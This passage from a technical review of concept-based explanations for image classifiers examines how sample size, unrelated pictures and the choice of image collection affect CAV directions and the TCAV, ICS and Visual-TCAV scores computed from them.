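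To measure accuracy, Schnoor and colleagues compared each picture's score with the sign given by a reference CAV, which they estimated from separate images. They built one reference by pooling birds across species and comparing those with an attribute to those without it. They built another by making this comparison within each species and then averaging over species. The pooled reference can pick up the species along with the attribute. For example, if most birds with a red crown are woodpeckers, its direction for "red crown" is partly a direction for "woodpecker".

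$\alpha^\dagger$ agreed best with the pooled reference, while $\alpha^*$ generally did better against the balanced one. As the number of examples increased, the class-level error of some smooth scores against the balanced reference rose slightly, because the random error shrank and no longer masked the systematic difference between the two directions. Both references are CAVs, so the experiment tests how well a small sample reproduces a large one, not whether the network uses the attribute.

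For a fixed set of examples and a sign-based score, there is a strong case for using $\alpha^*$ rather than splitting the examples, because the bird results agree with the proof. The choice matters less when random pictures are very easy to get, because an analyst can then run TCAV many times with a large random set each time. This reduces the pull towards 0.5, but the runs share the same concept pictures, which limits how much averaging can help.

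Both groups recommend using all the pictures at once to compute the CAV itself. The same should hold for ICS and Visual-TCAV, which don't count signs. Splitting the pictures could significantly harm ICS, because its score shrinks when the CAV is noisy. In the earlier model of a layer with 1,200 activations, a CAV from 60 pictures per set has a squared cosine of 0.09 with the true direction. Four CAVs from 15 pictures per set have a squared cosine of 0.02 each, and averaging their scores would not restore the 0.09.

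### Thirty pictures for Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues tested how many concept pictures Visual-TCAV needs, using the last layer of one ResNet50V2. They started with 120 pictures of "striped" and 75 of "steeple", drew smaller subsets at random 50 times, and recomputed each concept's average attribution over the same 50 test images. With 30 pictures, the mean absolute error was below 0.01 for both concepts, and the pooled CAV stayed very close to the original. Five pictures still gave a rough estimate. They suggest using 30 to 50 pictures, but say firm conclusions would require testing more concepts and networks.

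An error below 0.01 is encouraging, but it understates how much the scores of two analysts with separate pictures would differ, because each subset is drawn from the full set it is compared with. If the error in the score is proportional to the error in the average activation, two separate sets of 30 would differ by about 1.6 times as much for "striped" and 1.8 times as much for "steeple". That is still under 0.02, but the average changes from switching Visual-TCAV's baseline are also about 0.02. A small difference between two baselines, each tested with its own pictures, could therefore come from the pictures alone.

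The result may not carry over to ICS. ICS keeps every location in the layer, and the n/d experiment on coloured bars showed that it can shrink when there are few pictures relative to dimensions.

De Santis and colleagues also added unrelated pictures to the concept sets, up to one for every real example. The attribution changed little. In the worst case, adding 30 unrelated pictures to 30 real ones raised it slightly. They explain the increase by noise from the background and a lower upper bound for the concept map, which depends on the example pictures.

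Most of this robustness comes from computing the CAV as a difference of means. If half of the "striped" pictures are really random pictures, the average of the set moves halfway towards the random average. The CAV becomes half as long but on average keeps its direction, and Visual-TCAV corrects for the change in length when it rescales the channel weights. If half of the striped pictures showed shirts, however, the CAV would turn towards "shirt", and rescaling would not correct that.

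### Changing the image collection

Systematic differences of this kind arise when two analysts take their examples from different sources. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They used logistic regression on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". In the layer's 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two collections produced almost unrelated directions.

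The collections also differ in what their images show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A classifier can rely on clues in one collection, such as the usual surroundings of a rock, that may be useless or misleading in the other.

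Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions of the CAVs, not the TCAV scores computed from them. Another explanation method they applied to the same network, a weighted list of labelled concepts, did give different results when the image collection changed. "Dog" was among the most important concepts for "cornfield" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The researchers tested TCAV on only one network. They also didn't report how similar two CAVs from the same collection would be, so sampling error could explain part of the low similarity.

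Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, tested how CAVs change when the example pictures are resampled or come from a different source. They took pictures from Wikimedia Commons and usually trained each CAV on 200 concept pictures and 200 others. When they resampled only the other pictures, the average similarity between CAVs was 0.71 to 0.75 in the image model data2vec and 0.62 to 0.67 in a vision transformer. When they replaced Wikimedia with Pascal as the source for concepts such as "bicycle" and "sheep", the similarity fell to between 0.15 and 0.35 in data2vec and was 0.2 to 0.5 in a version of data2vec fine-tuned for classification.

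Changing the source therefore seems to turn the CAV much further than redrawing the random pictures does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the redrawing test used broader concepts ("sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle") and kept the concept pictures fixed. A test with new concept pictures from the same source would show how much of the gap is due to the source itself. *Explaining Explainability* describes training several CAVs for one concept, each with different random pictures, and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. An analyst could also redraw the concept pictures from the same source and compare the resulting average with the similarity between sources.

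A CAV built from one source's images can still recognise the concept in another's. In the later layers, Tětková and colleagues' Wikimedia CAVs classified Pascal images with 65% to 85% accuracy before fine-tuning and 73% to 97% after, compared with 80% to 90% on Wikimedia images. Two CAVs can point in very different directions and both recognise a bicycle, so both could pass the permutation test, which measures only recognition.

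But concept scores depend on the direction. In the last-layer example with a logit of 3, a CAV at 60° to the weight vector gives an ICS of 0.113. A second CAV with a similarity of 0.25 to the first could lie anywhere from 16° to 136° from the weight vector, so its ICS could be anything from 0 to 0.42 and its TCAV score could be 0 or 1. These are geometric limits, and real scores may differ less.

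Tětková and colleagues' results also suggest that 30 pictures, the advised number, is not safe for every method. With 30 or 50 examples, their classifiers' accuracy was fairly low for some concepts and varied from layer to layer. Accuracy steadied above 200 examples and was highest with 1,000. These findings and those of De Santis and colleagues can both be right, because De Santis and colleagues measured the change in an attribution from an averaged CAV in one layer.

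Ramaswamy and colleagues advise analysts to choose a collection that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on each collection to imitate its original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is more like the training data. Tětková and colleagues put more weight on what the analyst means by the concept. An analyst interested in bedrooms with people in them may be right to prefer Pascal, and in that case the difference between its CAV and ADE20k's would not be an error.

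Mixing image sources within one analysis is harder to defend. De Santis and colleagues use 120 pictures from a texture collection for some concepts, 30 from search engines for others, and 200 computer-generated pictures for concepts such as "pews" and "arches". When "steeple" and "arches" get different scores for "church", part of the difference could come from comparing photographs with generated images. Scoring both concepts with both kinds of picture would show how much.
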